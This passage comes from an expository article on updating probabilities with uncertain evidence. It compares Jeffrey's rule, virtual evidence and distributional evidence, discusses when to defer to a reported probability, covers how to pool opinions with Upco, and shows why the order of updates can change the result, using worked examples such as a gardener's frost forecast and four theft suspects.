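| A likelihood for what someone observed | "This look is four times as likely with a positive result" | Virtual evidence |
| How the observed quantity is distributed, given the hidden one | "This patient's results are positive 80 per cent of the time" | Distributional evidence |

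In 2021 David Tolpin and colleagues introduced distributional evidence, a method that treats the whole distribution as the thing observed. For each hypothesis, it raises the probability of every possible result to the power of that result's share of the distribution and multiplies these together. This gives .9 to the power .8, times .1 to the power .2, or .58, for an ill patient, and .09 for a healthy one. Leaving aside a normalising factor, the probability of disease is then about 6 per cent, so "80 per cent" now has three possible answers. The calculation gives a distribution the weight of a single observation. If the 80 per cent came from a hundred independent tests on one patient, using all hundred results would make the disease practically certain.

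Munk and colleagues ran three experiments to find out how much a wrong reading matters. In each one they stipulated the correct reading and applied all three methods to the same numbers.

The first example used bell-shaped curves for a hidden quantity, a measurable one equal to it plus some noise, and a report about the measurable one. In one version, the old beliefs put the measurable quantity near −10, and the report put it near 2 with a standard deviation of 2. Jeffrey's rule, which is correct here, centred the estimate of the hidden quantity at about −0.4. Virtual evidence centred it at about −4.7 if we take the report's standard deviation as the size of the measurement error. In another version, the old beliefs were vague and the report was precise, so it hardly mattered whether we replaced the old opinion or multiplied by it, and all three methods gave practically the same curve.

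In the second experiment, a student estimates the acceleration due to gravity by timing a ball that falls one metre. The stopwatch reads .43 seconds, with an error of .025 seconds because the student may press the button early or late. The correct method is virtual evidence, since the error describes how the reading depends on the true time. Jeffrey's rule gave a different curve, but both curves comfortably included the true value of 9.81 metres per second squared. Distributional evidence gave a much narrower curve that almost ruled out the true value, because it treated one uncertain reading as an exact description of how the fall times vary.

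The third experiment concerned a simulated planet modelled on Kepler-90g, which orbits its star every 210 days. Astronomers often work out when a planet passes in front of its star, then use these times to estimate its orbit. Munk and colleagues simulated seven such passages, with an error of 20 minutes on each reported time, and took Jeffrey's rule to be correct. All three methods agreed about the shape and angles of the orbit, but Jeffrey's rule gave a significantly different estimate of its period.

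These experiments show that a wrong reading can do harm but doesn't always. They don't test the guideline itself, because each experiment assumes the correct reading. In the planet example, the correct reading is debatable. If the first stage of the analysis estimated the times without using the orbit, its figures reflect only the star's light, and there is a good argument for combining them with the orbital model's predictions. Munk and colleagues do warn that the input to Jeffrey's rule can be inconsistent with the model.

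The nurse example has the same difficulty. Taken literally, "I am 80 per cent sure that it was positive" gives a probability for the result, so the guideline recommends Jeffrey's rule. But if she based the number only on the strip, Jeffrey's rule gives a probability of disease that is four times too high. The guideline works well for people who choose their words carefully, such as statisticians who publish a likelihood. For other speakers, how they arrived at the number matters more than how they worded it.

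### The meanings of "soft evidence"

Inconsistent terminology makes these mistakes more likely. Ben Mrad and colleagues found that researchers and software companies use "soft evidence" in incompatible senses. The computer scientist Marco Valtorta and others use it for a new probability distribution that replaces the old one and that later information must not change. Many other researchers use it for a likelihood ratio, as did the documentation of at least four of the programs in the 2014 review. One paper uses it for the information that a variable does not have a certain value, for example that a cloth is not red. Jacobs uses "soft" only informally, for any evidence that falls short of certainty.

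Ben Mrad and colleagues recommend dropping the term and using names that say what the person has supplied.

| Their name | What the person supplies | What happens to the old probability | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard evidence | One member of the partition is true | The new value is 1 | Observation, finding |
| Likelihood evidence | A likelihood ratio | The ratio multiplies the old odds | Virtual evidence, sometimes soft evidence |
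| Probabilistic evidence | New probabilities, all things considered | The new probabilities replace the old ones | Sometimes soft evidence |

They further divide probabilistic evidence by whether later information may change the new probabilities. Philosophers also call Pearl's method "virtual conditionalization". *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* uses this name and argues that free but uncertain evidence never has a negative expected value for someone who updates by the method, provided the possible pieces of evidence form a partition.

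In the handwriting program, the same figures can belong to different rows of the table depending on when the user enters them. Suppose the user knows the letter frequencies for English but the network has no variable for the language. Before the program has read the blur, these frequencies can replace the network's old probabilities for the letter, because they take account of everything known so far. After the program has read the blur, replacing its probabilities with these frequencies would erase what it had found, because the frequencies don't take account of the blur.

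Netica, one program in the 2014 review, reduced the risk of confusion by having users enter the two kinds of number separately. Users entered likelihoods as a "likelihood finding". For Jeffrey's rule, they used a function called "calibration" to enter the probability of each value given all observations. The probability of the disease would be 3.1 per cent if the doctor entered the nurse's .8 and .2 as likelihoods and 12.3 per cent if the doctor entered them as a calibration.

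## When should a reported probability replace one's own?

If a neighbour tells the gardener that he gives frost a probability of .7, she becomes certain that he gave this figure, but not of anything about the frost. She can therefore conditionalize on his report as she would on any other fact. If the result matches what Jeffrey's rule gives with .7 as the input, she can adopt his figure in place of her own.

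### Conditionalizing on a report

Let R be the fact that a source gives E probability r. By the law of total probability, a hearer who conditionalizes on R gives any other proposition A the probability

P(A | R) = P(A | E and R) × P(E | R) + P(A | not-E and R) × P(not-E | R).

Jeffrey's rule, with r as the new probability of E, gives

Q(A) = P(A | E) × r + P(A | not-E) × (1 − r).

The formulas agree for every A exactly when deference and rigidity both hold. Deference means that the hearer's probability for E, given that the source has reported r, is r, or P(E | R) = r. Rigidity here means that conditioning on R does not change the probabilities conditional on E or on not-E.

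If both conditions hold, substituting r and the old conditional probabilities into the first formula gives Jeffrey's rule. Conversely, if the two formulas agree for every A, and r is neither 0 nor 1, then both conditions hold. When A is E, conditionalizing gives P(E | R) and Jeffrey's rule gives r, so deference holds. Rigidity holds because any change that follows Jeffrey's rule is rigid.

A can't be the report itself, or anything else that the report bears on directly. The gardener is now certain that her neighbour said ".7" and knows that he is awake, but Jeffrey's rule applied to frost and no frost would give the wrong probability for both. The rule can only give the right answers about matters that the report affects through the frost.

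### A source who knows everything the hearer knows

Suppose the gardener's sister has read the same forecast and also gives frost a probability of .2. She goes outside while the gardener stays in bed. She will see exactly one of four things, and the sisters agree beforehand on how probable each one is and what it would imply about frost.

| What the sister sees | Probability | Frost, given this | Product |
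|---|---|---|---|
| Ice on the puddles | .10 | .70 | .07 |
| A white roof | .10 | .70 | .07 |
| Wet grass | .30 | .10 | .03 |
| Dry grass | .50 | .06 | .03 |
| Total | 1 | | .20 |

The sister comes back and says only ".7". The gardener can work out that the sister saw either ice or a white roof, but not which. This makes no difference, because frost has a probability of .7 in either case. The gardener's probability for frost given the report is therefore (.07 + .07) ÷ (.10 + .10), or .7, and deference holds.

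The argument works for any source who shares the hearer's starting probabilities, has all the hearer's evidence and conditionalizes on something more. A report of r rules out every finding that would not have led the source to r. Each remaining finding would have led the hearer to r as well, so her average over them is also r. The gardener can replace her old probability of .2 with her sister's .7 without losing any evidence, because the forecast behind the .2 also contributed to the .7.

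Deferring to a reported probability doesn't guarantee rigidity, because the report can also change probabilities conditional on the proposition. Ice and white roofs might be signs of a hard frost, which kills 90 per cent of seedlings, while a frost that leaves the grass merely wet or dry kills 40 per cent. Averaging over all four findings gives the gardener an old probability of .75 for dead seedlings given frost. After her sister's report, that conditional probability should be .9. The gardener should still adopt .7 for frost, but her probability of dead seedlings should be .7 × .9 + .3 × .1 = .66. Jeffrey's rule with the old conditional probabilities gives .555.

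*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which two people share all their information and agree on a probability. One then collects more evidence while the other learns nothing. When the first person reports a new probability, the second should adopt it, as long as the first isn't forgetful and the second knows this.

Philosophers have treated several kinds of source in this way. Roussos (2020) recounts in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* that Haim Gaifman defined an expert in 1988 as someone whose probability a person will adopt merely on learning what it is. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle of 1984 applies to one's own future opinions. If I learn that I will give frost a probability of .7 tomorrow, I should give it .7 today. My future self usually meets the sister's conditions, because it starts with my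 present opinions and then learns more, but not if I expect to forget something or be drunk. David Lewis's Principal Principle of 1980 treats objective chance as an expert, unless the person has what Lewis called inadmissible information. For example, someone who has already seen a fair coin land should not give heads a probability of 1/2.

*Deference done better* argues that the usual Reflection-style principles become inconsistent when applied to "modest" experts, who doubt their own expertise. A hearer who learns that a particular set of opinions, O, is the expert's becomes certain that it is. But if the expert is modest, O gives this proposition a probability below 1, so the hearer can't match O on every proposition. The paper instead defines deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision with their opinions rather than one's own. The sister doesn't raise this problem, because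 she is certain of what she saw.

Roussos defends deference to real experts by appeal to calibration. Forecasters are calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the things to which they give probability .7 turn out to be true. Few experts are perfectly calibrated, but a layperson will usually do better by adopting their figures than by keeping an uninformed opinion. This is a good reason for people who know little about the subject to defer. But a calibrated forecast of .7 justifies a probability of .7 only for someone who has no relevant evidence that the forecaster lacked. If a weather app gives frost a probability of .7 and the gardener's thermometer shows ten degrees above freezing, the app's good record does not justify ignoring the thermometer.

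Roussos proposes leaving R out of the model. The hearer adopts the expert's figure as their new probability and uses Jeffrey's rule to update the rest. If an app gives a 60 per cent chance of rain in London this evening, the hearer sets the probability of rain to .6 and recalculates the probability of being late. This avoids the unrealistic demand that hearers have a prior for every figure that every expert might report. It also avoids requiring a prior for things they have never considered, such as a hurricane in London, which experts often talk about. Someone who had no opinion about a hurricane loses nothing by adopting the expert's. But without R in the model, hearers who have evidence of their own can't work out whether they should defer.

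### When the hearer has evidence too

Suppose two people each assign E a probability of .5 and then gather evidence separately. The first reaches .9 and then hears that the second has reached .7. If the first person replaces .9 with .7, they become less confident in E after learning that someone else also found evidence for it.

To find the right answer, let X be the hearer's evidence and Y the source's. Assume that X and Y are independent given E, and also independent given not-E. Their Bayes factors then multiply, so

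new odds = starting odds × Bayes factor of X × Bayes factor of Y.

Each person's Bayes factor is their present odds divided by the starting odds, so

new odds = hearer's odds × source's odds ÷ starting odds.

In the example, the odds are 9 × 2.33 ÷ 1, or 21, a probability of about .95. This is Pearl's multiplication, with the source's odds divided by the starting odds as the likelihood ratio.

The starting point matters a great deal. In every row below, the hearer is at .9 and the source reports .7.

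| Shared starting probability | Bayes factor, hearer's evidence | Bayes factor, source's evidence | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | 36 | 9.33 | .988 |
| .50 | 9 | 2.33 | .955 |
| .70 | 3.86 | 1 | .900 |
| .75 | 3 | .78 | .875 |
| .90 | 1 | .26 | .700 |

Replacement gives .7 in every row, but that is correct only if both people started at .9, because then the hearer has learned nothing since, or has learned things that cancel out. If they started at .7, the source's evidence was neutral and the hearer should keep their own probability.

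We can also see the mistake by doing the calculation in a different order. Someone who had stayed at the shared starting point should adopt the source's .7, as the gardener adopted her sister's probability. The hearer can begin the same way but then has to add back their own evidence, a step that replacement leaves out. In the example that started at .5, this means multiplying odds of 2.33 by 9, which again gives odds of 21.

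Easwaran and colleagues reach the same multiplication by conditionalizing on the fact that the report was made. Suppose the hearer expects a figure rounded to the nearest tenth and thinks higher figures are more likely if E is true. If the likelihood of a figure is proportional to its size, the chance of hearing .7 given E is 7/55, because the possible figures from 0 to 1 add up to 5.5. If the pattern is reversed when E is false, the chance is then 3/55. The report favours E by 7 to 3, so the hearer's odds rise from 9:1 to 21:1. Easwaran and colleagues call the resulting rule Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". They offer it as a shortcut for people who don't have such detailed expectations, and they regard conditionalization as the real standard.

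Upco can leave two people more confident than either was before. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy and defend it with an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is .97 sure of the right dose for a patient, and an equally qualified colleague independently arrives at .96. Adopting the colleague's probability would lower the doctor's confidence to .96, and averaging the two would lower it to .965. But the colleague has confirmed the dose, so the doctor should become more confident. In another example, two people watch a horse race and each is .8 sure that Horse A won. If both gave Horse A a .5 chance of winning beforehand, and their errors are independent, their confidence should rise to about .94.

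Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, show that a weighted average of the hearer's probability and the experts' can follow from Bayes' theorem when the hearer has specified only the mean of the probabilities the experts might give and wants a formula that meets a certain consistency condition. If the hearer also considers the experts independent given E and given not-E, a product formula follows instead. Bradley (2017), in *Learning from others*, finds that when Bayesian principles require a hearer to defer fully or partly to other people's opinions, averaging is compatible with those requirements only in trivial circumstances.

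To use the odds formula, the hearer must know the source's starting probability. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, point out that people sometimes reveal it by saying what they used to think and what they think now. Some scientific fields also have a conventional prior from which everyone begins. If the hearer and the source started at different probabilities, the hearer should divide the source's new odds by the source's starting odds, then multiply the hearer's own odds by the result. For example, someone at .9 who hears that the source has moved from .3 to .7 should multiply odds of 9 by 5.44, which gives 49, or a probability of .98.

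A hearer who can't find out the source's prior can still multiply their own probability by the source's. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that this is equivalent to blending the two priors and then conditionalizing on both bodies of evidence, which can be reasonable if the source's prior also deserves some weight.

### Independence depends on the question

Pettigrew and Weisberg use a coin of unknown bias to explain when multiplying probabilities works. Two people start by treating every bias as equally probable, and each tosses the coin 20 times in private. One gets 5 heads and the other 15. If they share their probabilities for every possible bias, then multiply and rescale them, they reach exactly the opinion of someone who saw 20 heads in 40 tosses. Replacement would discard one person's 20 tosses. Averaging would give a curve with two humps, as if the coin were probably biased one way or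 the other.

Multiplying the odds gives the wrong answer if the two people report only their probabilities for heads on the next toss. If each got 15 heads in 20 tosses, each should give heads on the next toss a probability of 16/22, or .727. Multiplying the odds gives .877, but their combined 30 heads in 40 tosses justify only 31/42, or .738. The tosses are independent given the coin's bias, but not given how the next toss will land. If it lands heads, the coin is more likely to favour heads, which makes the heads that both people saw more likely. Pettigrew and Weisberg note that a slightly adjusted average gives the right answer in this case.

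So whether two bodies of evidence are independent can depend on the question. Before multiplying, a hearer needs to check whether the two would be unrelated once the answer to this question was known.

### Evidence that both people have

Multiplying also gives the wrong result if hearer and source share some of their evidence. Suppose two neighbours start at .5 for frost and both hear a forecast that favours it by 3 to 1, which takes them to .75. Each then looks at their own garden, and the first ends up at .9 and the second at .7. If the first neighbour hears the second's figure and uses .5 as the shared starting point, the result is .955, which counts the forecast twice.

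The correct starting point is .75, the neighbours' probability of frost before they learned anything separately. As the table above shows, the new probability should then be .875. The second neighbour's garden was evidence against frost and lowered their probability from .75 to .7, so their report should make the first neighbour a little less confident.

Easwaran and colleagues prove that when several people have all taken account of the same evidence, multiplying their odds counts that evidence once for each person. They correct for this by starting from the probability that everyone would have on the shared evidence alone. In their example, friends planning a beach day in Southern California all know that it is sunny there on 80 per cent of days. If two friends each report .8, they give the third no new information. If all three have looked at separate evidence and each reached .9, the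 combined odds are 9 × 9 × 9 ÷ (4 × 4), or about 46, which is a probability of .98.

With the starting odds defined this way, the odds formula also covers the sister's case. If the hearer has only the shared evidence, the hearer's odds equal the starting odds, so the two cancel and leave the source's odds. If the source has only the shared evidence, the source's odds cancel with the starting odds, and the hearer should keep their own.

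This explains why even two better-informed sources can't both replace the hearer's opinion. In another case from Easwaran and colleagues, three people agree on .7, then two of them separately collect more evidence and each arrive at .8. The third should adopt the first .8 she hears, but she then has evidence that the second person lacks, so she shouldn't simply adopt the second .8 as well. Multiplying the two reported odds and dividing by the odds they all started with gives 4 × 4 ÷ 2.33, or a probability of about .87. Roussos acknowledges that his model can't handle disagreement between experts, because if a hearer defers to them in turn, the last report dominates.

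It isn't always clear what evidence people share. Easwaran and colleagues use the example of two people who can tell male chicks from female ones but can't say how. They look at the same chick, and one gives a probability of .7 that it is male, while the other gives .9. Although they had the same view of the chick, they may have responded to different features, in which case their opinions may be nearly independent. If both responded to the same feature, one report adds little to the other. Easwaran and colleagues doubt that we can always separate a person's evidence from their response to it.

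### Agents with authority over a variable

*Soft Evidential Update for Probabilistic Multiagent Systems* (Valtorta, Kim and Vomlel, 2001) describes programs, called agents, that replace their own probabilities with reported ones. Each agent has its own Bayesian network, and exactly one agent has authority over each shared variable. That agent publishes its probabilities for the variable, and the other agents that use the variable subscribe and adopt them. Valtorta and colleagues say that a subscriber should treat its earlier opinion as "a guess to be replaced", not as a prior to combine with the message. As long as messages never travel in a circle, all agents that share a variable end up with the same probabilities for it.

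This design assumes that nothing in a subscriber's model could improve the publisher's opinion. This is the sister's condition in another form, since the subscriber must have no evidence about the variable beyond what the publisher has. Valtorta and colleagues recommend Pearl's method when the publisher may have missed something relevant.

Giving an agent authority doesn't make the assumption true. In one of their examples, an object's position depends on its speed, and a separate sensor agent reports the speed. Suppose the main agent has also tracked the object's position, which favours "fast" over "slow" by 4 to 1. If the sensor gets a poor signal and reports .5 for each, replacement moves the main agent from .8 back to .5 and discards what it learned by tracking. The designers could avoid this by also sending the position to the sensor agent, so that its report takes account of both the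 position and the signal.

Another solution is to narrow what the publisher has authority over. Valtorta and colleagues describe a farmer who wants to know whether a cow is pregnant and gets probabilities from a urine-test expert and a scanning expert. The farmer's network can contain one variable for the test result the expert reports and another for the farmer's own view of the result. The expert's probabilities replace the farmer's only for the reported result. Suppose the expert gives a positive result a probability of .8, and the farmer thinks 90% of the expert's positives are right and 5% of the expert's negatives should have been positive. The farmer's probability for a positive result is then .8 × .9 + .2 × .05 = .73. Even an expert with known faults has authority over their own report, so replacement is correct in more cases than it might seem.

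Messages can also cause double counting. If two agents get their information from a third and then report to a fourth, the fourth may treat one observation as two. Valtorta and colleagues call this the rumour problem and leave it to other work. People have the same problem when the neighbour's .7 comes partly from something the gardener told him the day before.

### Known frequencies

Replacement is also correct when someone applies a general model to a group whose make-up they know. Ben Mrad and colleagues use a medical network called Asia, whose variables include smoking, shortness of breath and a recent visit to Asia. Suppose a doctor applies the network to the workers of one factory, and a survey shows that a tenth of them smoke. The network's probability for smoking was an estimate for the general population, while the survey counted the workers themselves, so the survey figure should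 replace it. If bronchitis affects 60 per cent of smokers and 30 per cent of other people, its rate would be 45 per cent in a population where half smoke, but .1 × .6 + .9 × .3, or 33 per cent, in the factory.

The count settles the proportion for the group, but the probability for any one member can still change. Ben Mrad and colleagues imagine a worker, Mr Flipo, about whom the doctor knows only that he works at the factory. Half of its workers are short of breath and a tenth smoke, so the doctor should give Mr Flipo probabilities of .5 and .1 for these. If the doctor then learns that he recently visited Asia, both probabilities may change. But if the doctor knew about the visit before getting the factory's figures, they can't simply replace the probabilities for Mr Flipo, because they don't reflect his trip.

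A count from another group needs more judgement. In an example from Diaconis and Zabell's *Some Alternatives to Bayes' Rule* (1983), a hospital plans three trials of a new operation, each of which may succeed or fail, so there are eight possible outcomes. A colleague then reports that another hospital has performed the operation 100 times, with 80 successes. This is clearly relevant, but it isn't one of the eight outcomes or any combination of them, so the surgeon can't conditionalize on it directly. Diaconis and Zabell call this unanticipated knowledge.

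They suggest grouping the outcomes by the number of successes. The surgeon thought beforehand that the order of successes and failures didn't matter, so "success, failure, failure" was as probable as "failure, failure, success". The colleague's report contains no information about order, so this should remain true. The outcomes in each group therefore keep equal shares of the group's probability, so rigidity holds. The surgeon has to reassess only the probabilities of the four groups, and Jeffrey's rule gives the rest.

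Diaconis and Zabell don't give figures, so these are ours. Suppose the surgeon at first considered every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally probable, which gave each number of successes a probability of 1/4. After 80 successes in 100 operations, the new probabilities are as follows.

| Successes in three trials | Number of outcomes | Old probability | New probability | New probability of each outcome |
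|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | .25 | .010 | .010 |
| 1 | 3 | .25 | .103 | .034 |
| 2 | 3 | .25 | .383 | .128 |
| 3 | 1 | .25 | .505 | .505 |

The probability that the first trial succeeds rises from .5 to about .79, which is (1/3)(.103) + (2/3)(.383) + .505.

The new values are the surgeon's own judgement on all the evidence, and the 80 per cent isn't one of them. It is close to the surgeon's new probability for the first trial only because the surgeon had no earlier data. If the surgeon's own hospital had done 50 of these operations with 25 successes, and the two hospitals treated similar patients, the surgeon should expect a success rate of about 105 in 150, or 70 per cent. Adopting 80 per cent would ignore the hospital's record. The factory survey doesn't have this problem, because it covered the people to whom the doctor is applying the model.

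Diaconis and Zabell also discuss retrospective conditioning, in which the surgeon tries to imagine what probabilities they would have given to the colleague's report before hearing it. Diaconis and Zabell note that this assumes people can judge probabilities reasonably well as if they hadn't seen the data. The table's new probabilities come from a calculation of this kind, but Jeffrey's rule would have worked the same way if the surgeon had judged them directly.

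### The reports a hearer expects

A hearer can check whether it makes sense to defer to everything a source might report. Munk and colleagues call Jeffrey's rule consistent with a model if we can add the possible reports to the model so that conditionalizing on each one gives the probabilities in that report. They prove that this is possible exactly when we can assign each report a probability given each possible state of affairs so that Bayes' theorem returns the reported probabilities.

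For a yes-or-no question such as frost, this is the averaging condition that protected the gardener from the bookie, applied to someone else's figures. The hearer's prior must equal the average of the possible reports, weighted by how probable the hearer thinks each one is. The sister's figures meet this condition, since .2 × .7 + .3 × .1 + .5 × .06 = .2.

Suppose the gardener's probability of frost is still .2, and she has an app that shows either .7 or .1. She can adopt whichever figure it shows if she expects to see .7 on one morning in six, because 1/6 × .7 + 5/6 × .1 = .2. By Bayes' theorem, the app then shows .7 on about 58.3 per cent of frosty mornings and 6.25 per cent of others. The ratio of these is 9.33, the Bayes factor we found earlier for her move from .2 to .7.

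Now suppose the app shows only .7 or .3. She knows before looking that it will give frost at least .3, so she can't keep her prior of .2 and defer to both figures. If she would defer to either one, she should already have raised her own probability. For example, if records show that the app displays .7 on a quarter of mornings, her prior should be the weighted average, .4.

The gardener couldn't detect the problem from a single figure of .7, because a low enough figure on other mornings could balance it. The gardener has to consider every figure the app might show.

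Munk and colleagues also derive a limit on how vague reports can be. For a measured quantity, the average variance of the reports can't be larger than the variance the hearer's model already predicted. If an astronomer's model of an orbit predicted each passage of a planet to within 5 minutes, reports that always came with an uncertainty of 20 minutes would exceed this limit. An astronomer who replaced the predictions with them would become less certain about the time after every observation.

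A modeller usually can't check the full condition in a complicated model, so they may only be able to look for warning signs such as this one. When Jeffrey's rule is inconsistent with a model, Munk and colleagues suggest changing the model to fit the evidence or looking for better data. They also accept that someone might apply the rule anyway to revise the model itself. That person is no longer conditionalizing on the report within their old beliefs, and needs some other reason to trust the new figure more than the old one.

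## What happens when uncertain evidence arrives in several pieces?

When Jeffrey's rule revises the same partition twice, the first new probability has no effect on the final result. Suppose the gardener raises her probability of frost from .2 to .7 when she sees the pale lawn. Then a cloud covers the moon, the lawn goes dark, and she lowers it to .4. Neither revision changes her probability of dead seedlings given frost, .75, or given no frost, .1. Her probability of dead seedlings is therefore .4 × .75 + .6 × .1, or .36, the same as if she had moved straight from .2 to .4.

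If she had reached .4 first and .7 second, she would have ended at .7 for frost and .555 for dead seedlings, so the order of the inputs matters. This is harmless if her last figure takes account of both looks at the lawn, but if it reflects only the latest look, she has ignored the evidence from the earlier one.

### The four suspects

When two pieces of evidence concern different partitions, their order sometimes matters. Diaconis and Zabell imagine a theft with four suspects, each with a probability of .25. Suspects a and b are left-handed, and a and c are women. Evidence raises the probability that the thief is left-handed to .8, and later evidence puts the probability that the thief is a woman at .7.

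| Suspect | Start | After handedness | After sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, left-handed woman | .25 | .40 | .56 |
| b, left-handed man | .25 | .40 | .24 |
| c, right-handed woman | .25 | .10 | .14 |
| d, right-handed man | .25 | .10 | .06 |

The handedness evidence leaves the probability of a woman at .5, because a and c are now .4 and .1. The evidence about sex then multiplies both women's probabilities by .7 ÷ .5 and both men's by .3 ÷ .5. Afterwards a and b still add up to .8, so both inputs hold. If the evidence about sex comes first, a, b, c and d become .35, .15, .35 and .15, and the handedness evidence then changes them to the same final column.

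Diaconis and Zabell proved that the order makes no difference if and only if revising either partition leaves the other's probabilities unchanged, a condition they call Jeffrey independence. When it holds, each revision multiplies the probability of each possibility by the same number whether it comes first or last. Partitions that are independent in the ordinary sense always meet this condition, whatever the new probabilities are. For two yes-or-no questions whose probabilities both change, ordinary independence is also necessary. With three or more members in each partition, some inputs can satisfy the condition even though the partitions are dependent.

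Now suppose the suspects have unequal starting probabilities of .1, .2, .4 and .3, figures Jeffrey used in a 1988 paper. The probability that the culprit is a woman is one-third if the culprit is left-handed and four-sevenths if the culprit is right-handed. Suppose also that the handedness evidence sets the probability of "left-handed" at .5 and the other evidence sets the probability of "woman" at .5.

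| | Start | Handedness, then sex | Sex, then handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, left-handed woman | .10 | .184 | .167 |
| b, left-handed man | .20 | .304 | .333 |
| c, right-handed woman | .40 | .316 | .286 |
| d, right-handed man | .30 | .196 | .214 |
| Total for left-handed | .30 | .489 | .500 |
| Total for woman | .50 | .500 | .452 |

In both orders, the last input holds exactly, but the probability set by the earlier one has changed. Sometimes one order satisfies both inputs and the other doesn't. For example, if the input for "woman" had been .452, updating on the handedness evidence first would already have produced that value, and the second step would have changed nothing. In the opposite order, "woman" would have finished at about .41.

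Diaconis and Zabell don't regard this dependence on order as a real problem for the rule. They proved that if both orders preserve both inputs, they give the same result. So the results can differ only if at least one of them contradicts an input, and a person who still holds both inputs has no reason to accept that result.

### The complaint about order

This defence doesn't answer a more basic worry. Someone who conditionalizes on two facts ends up with the same beliefs whichever fact they learn first. A detective who hears uncertain testimony from two witnesses would expect the order not to matter there either, since the total evidence is the same.

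Wagner traces the complaint to two principles. The first is that the same two pieces of learning should lead to the same beliefs in either order, and he accepts it. The second is that the same learning always produces the same new probabilities, and he rejects it for the reason Carnap gave. Without the second principle, swapping two new probabilities isn't the same as swapping two pieces of evidence.

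The philosopher Marc Lange had made a similar argument in 2000, in terms of experiences. Suppose someone glances twice at a jelly bean in poor light. The first glance raises the probability that it is green from .1 to .8, and the second raises it to .9. We can reverse this sequence in two ways.

| Sequence | Probability of green | Bayes factors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | .1, then .8, then .9 | 36, then 2.25 |
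| New probabilities swapped | .1, then .9, then .8 | 81, then .44 |
| Bayes factors swapped | .1, then .2, then .9 | 2.25, then 36 |

In the second row, one glance is more than twice as strong as any in the original sequence and the other counts against green, so these can't be the original glances in reverse. The third row does reverse them. The weak glance comes first and raises the person's probability only from .1 to .2, then the strong one raises it to .9, the same final probability as before.

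The suspects' table has the same explanation. When the handedness evidence came first, it lowered "woman" to .452, and the evidence about sex then raised it to .5, a Bayes factor of 1.21. When the evidence about sex came first, it left "woman" at .5, a factor of 1. The two columns therefore describe different evidence. If the evidence about sex has a factor of 1.21 in both orders, it moves "woman" from .5 to .548 when it comes first. The handedness evidence, with its factor of 2.33, then produces probabilities of .184, .304, .316 and .196.

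Wagner's 2002 theorem generalizes this. Two revisions lead to the same beliefs in either order if the Bayes factors for each partition are the same in both orders. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. These conditions exclude cases like the jelly bean, where both revisions concern the same question. In those cases only the product of the factors matters, so two glances with a factor of 9 each would also raise the probability from .1 to .9, with .5 after the first glance.

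Jeffrey himself made a mistake on this point in the 1988 paper, where he tried to get the same result with relevance quotients, the ratios of new to old probability, which are simpler than Field's numbers. In the handedness-first order, the quotients for the evidence about sex are 1.105 for "woman" and .913 for "man". Jeffrey proposed using them unchanged when that evidence comes first. But "woman" and "man" both start at .5, and multiplying gives .553 and .457, which can't both be right because they add up to 1.009. Wagner reports that Jeffrey later fixed this, in work he never published, by rescaling the results to add up to 1 after each step, which gives .548 and .452. The quotients then differ slightly between the two orders, but the Bayes factors are the same, so rescaling is equivalent to multiplying the odds by the Bayes factors.

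### How far the reply goes

The philosopher Lisa Cassell objected to Lange's defence in 2020. She argued that if Lange is right, the inputs to Jeffrey's rule are unlike the inputs to conditionalization. She also argued that the rule is defective, either because the order of its inputs matters or because the things whose order doesn't matter are the wrong kind of thing to be inputs.

The objection has some force. "The alarm went off" is the same piece of evidence for everyone, and they can conditionalize on it whenever it arrives. An input of .9 combines evidence with one person's earlier opinion, so the person can't set it aside and use it later. Lange argues that the order of the experiences doesn't matter, but Jeffrey's rule takes probabilities as inputs, not experiences. Still, the objection shows only that .9 is a poor description of the evidence, and Jeffrey only needed it to be the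 person's opinion after receiving the evidence.

Bayes factors are more portable, but Garber's example of repeated glances shows that identical experiences can have different factors. Jonathan Weisberg has argued that a rule can't both ignore the order of the evidence and let background beliefs affect what an experience supports.

In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg apply the requirement about order to opinions read in a newspaper. A reader gives candidate X a .4 chance of winning one election and candidate Y a .5 chance of winning another. One columnist gives X .8, and a second gives Y .6. The reader can use some formula to combine each columnist's probability with their own, then adjust their other probabilities by Jeffrey's rule. One such formula, Upco, multiplies the odds, which keeps the calculation short.

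| | Old probability | X's column | Y's column | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both win | .3 | × 8 | × 6 | 14.4 | .62 |
| Only X wins | .1 | × 8 | × 4 | 3.2 | .14 |
| Only Y wins | .2 | × 2 | × 6 | 2.4 | .10 |
| Neither wins | .4 | × 2 | × 4 | 3.2 | .14 |

Reading the columns in the other order swaps the two multiplications but doesn't change the result. If the reader averages the figures instead, the probability that both candidates win is .456 after reading about X first and .479 after reading about Y first.

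Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that Upco is the only formula that always makes the order irrelevant, given four conditions. A higher opinion from one party must lead to a higher result when the other party is at .5. Two opinions of .5 must combine to .5. Small changes in the figures mustn't cause jumps, and it mustn't matter which party holds which figure. This last condition rules out ignoring every columnist, which also gives the same result in any order. It also limits the theorem to people who are equally well informed. Order should sometimes matter, though. In one of their examples, a pundit gives a serious opinion if interviewed first, but a wild one if interviewed second, out of insult.

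### Inputs that later evidence may change

When a new piece of evidence arrives, programmers have to decide what a computer should do with the earlier one. *Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences* (Peng, Zhang and Pan, 2010) shows the difficulty with a small network in which the variables B and C have probabilities of .44 and .45, and the user wants to change them to .7 and .3.

| What the program does | B | C |
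|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | .440 | .450 |
| Enters the likelihood ratio that brings B to .7 | .700 | .425 |
| Also enters the ratio that would have brought C from .45 to .3 | .712 | .279 |
| Instead, recalculates the ratio to bring C from .425 to .3 | .710 | .300 |

Converting both inputs into ratios at the start produces final probabilities that match neither input. Recalculating the ratio for C after updating on B gives C the required probability but moves B away from .7, as in the suspects' table.

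Whether this drift is a fault depends on what the .7 meant. Chan and Darwiche hold that an all-things-considered probability reflects only what the person knew when giving it, so later evidence may revise it and the order of the evidence should matter. Peng and colleagues treat each input as a true observation of a distribution and require the final beliefs to preserve that distribution.

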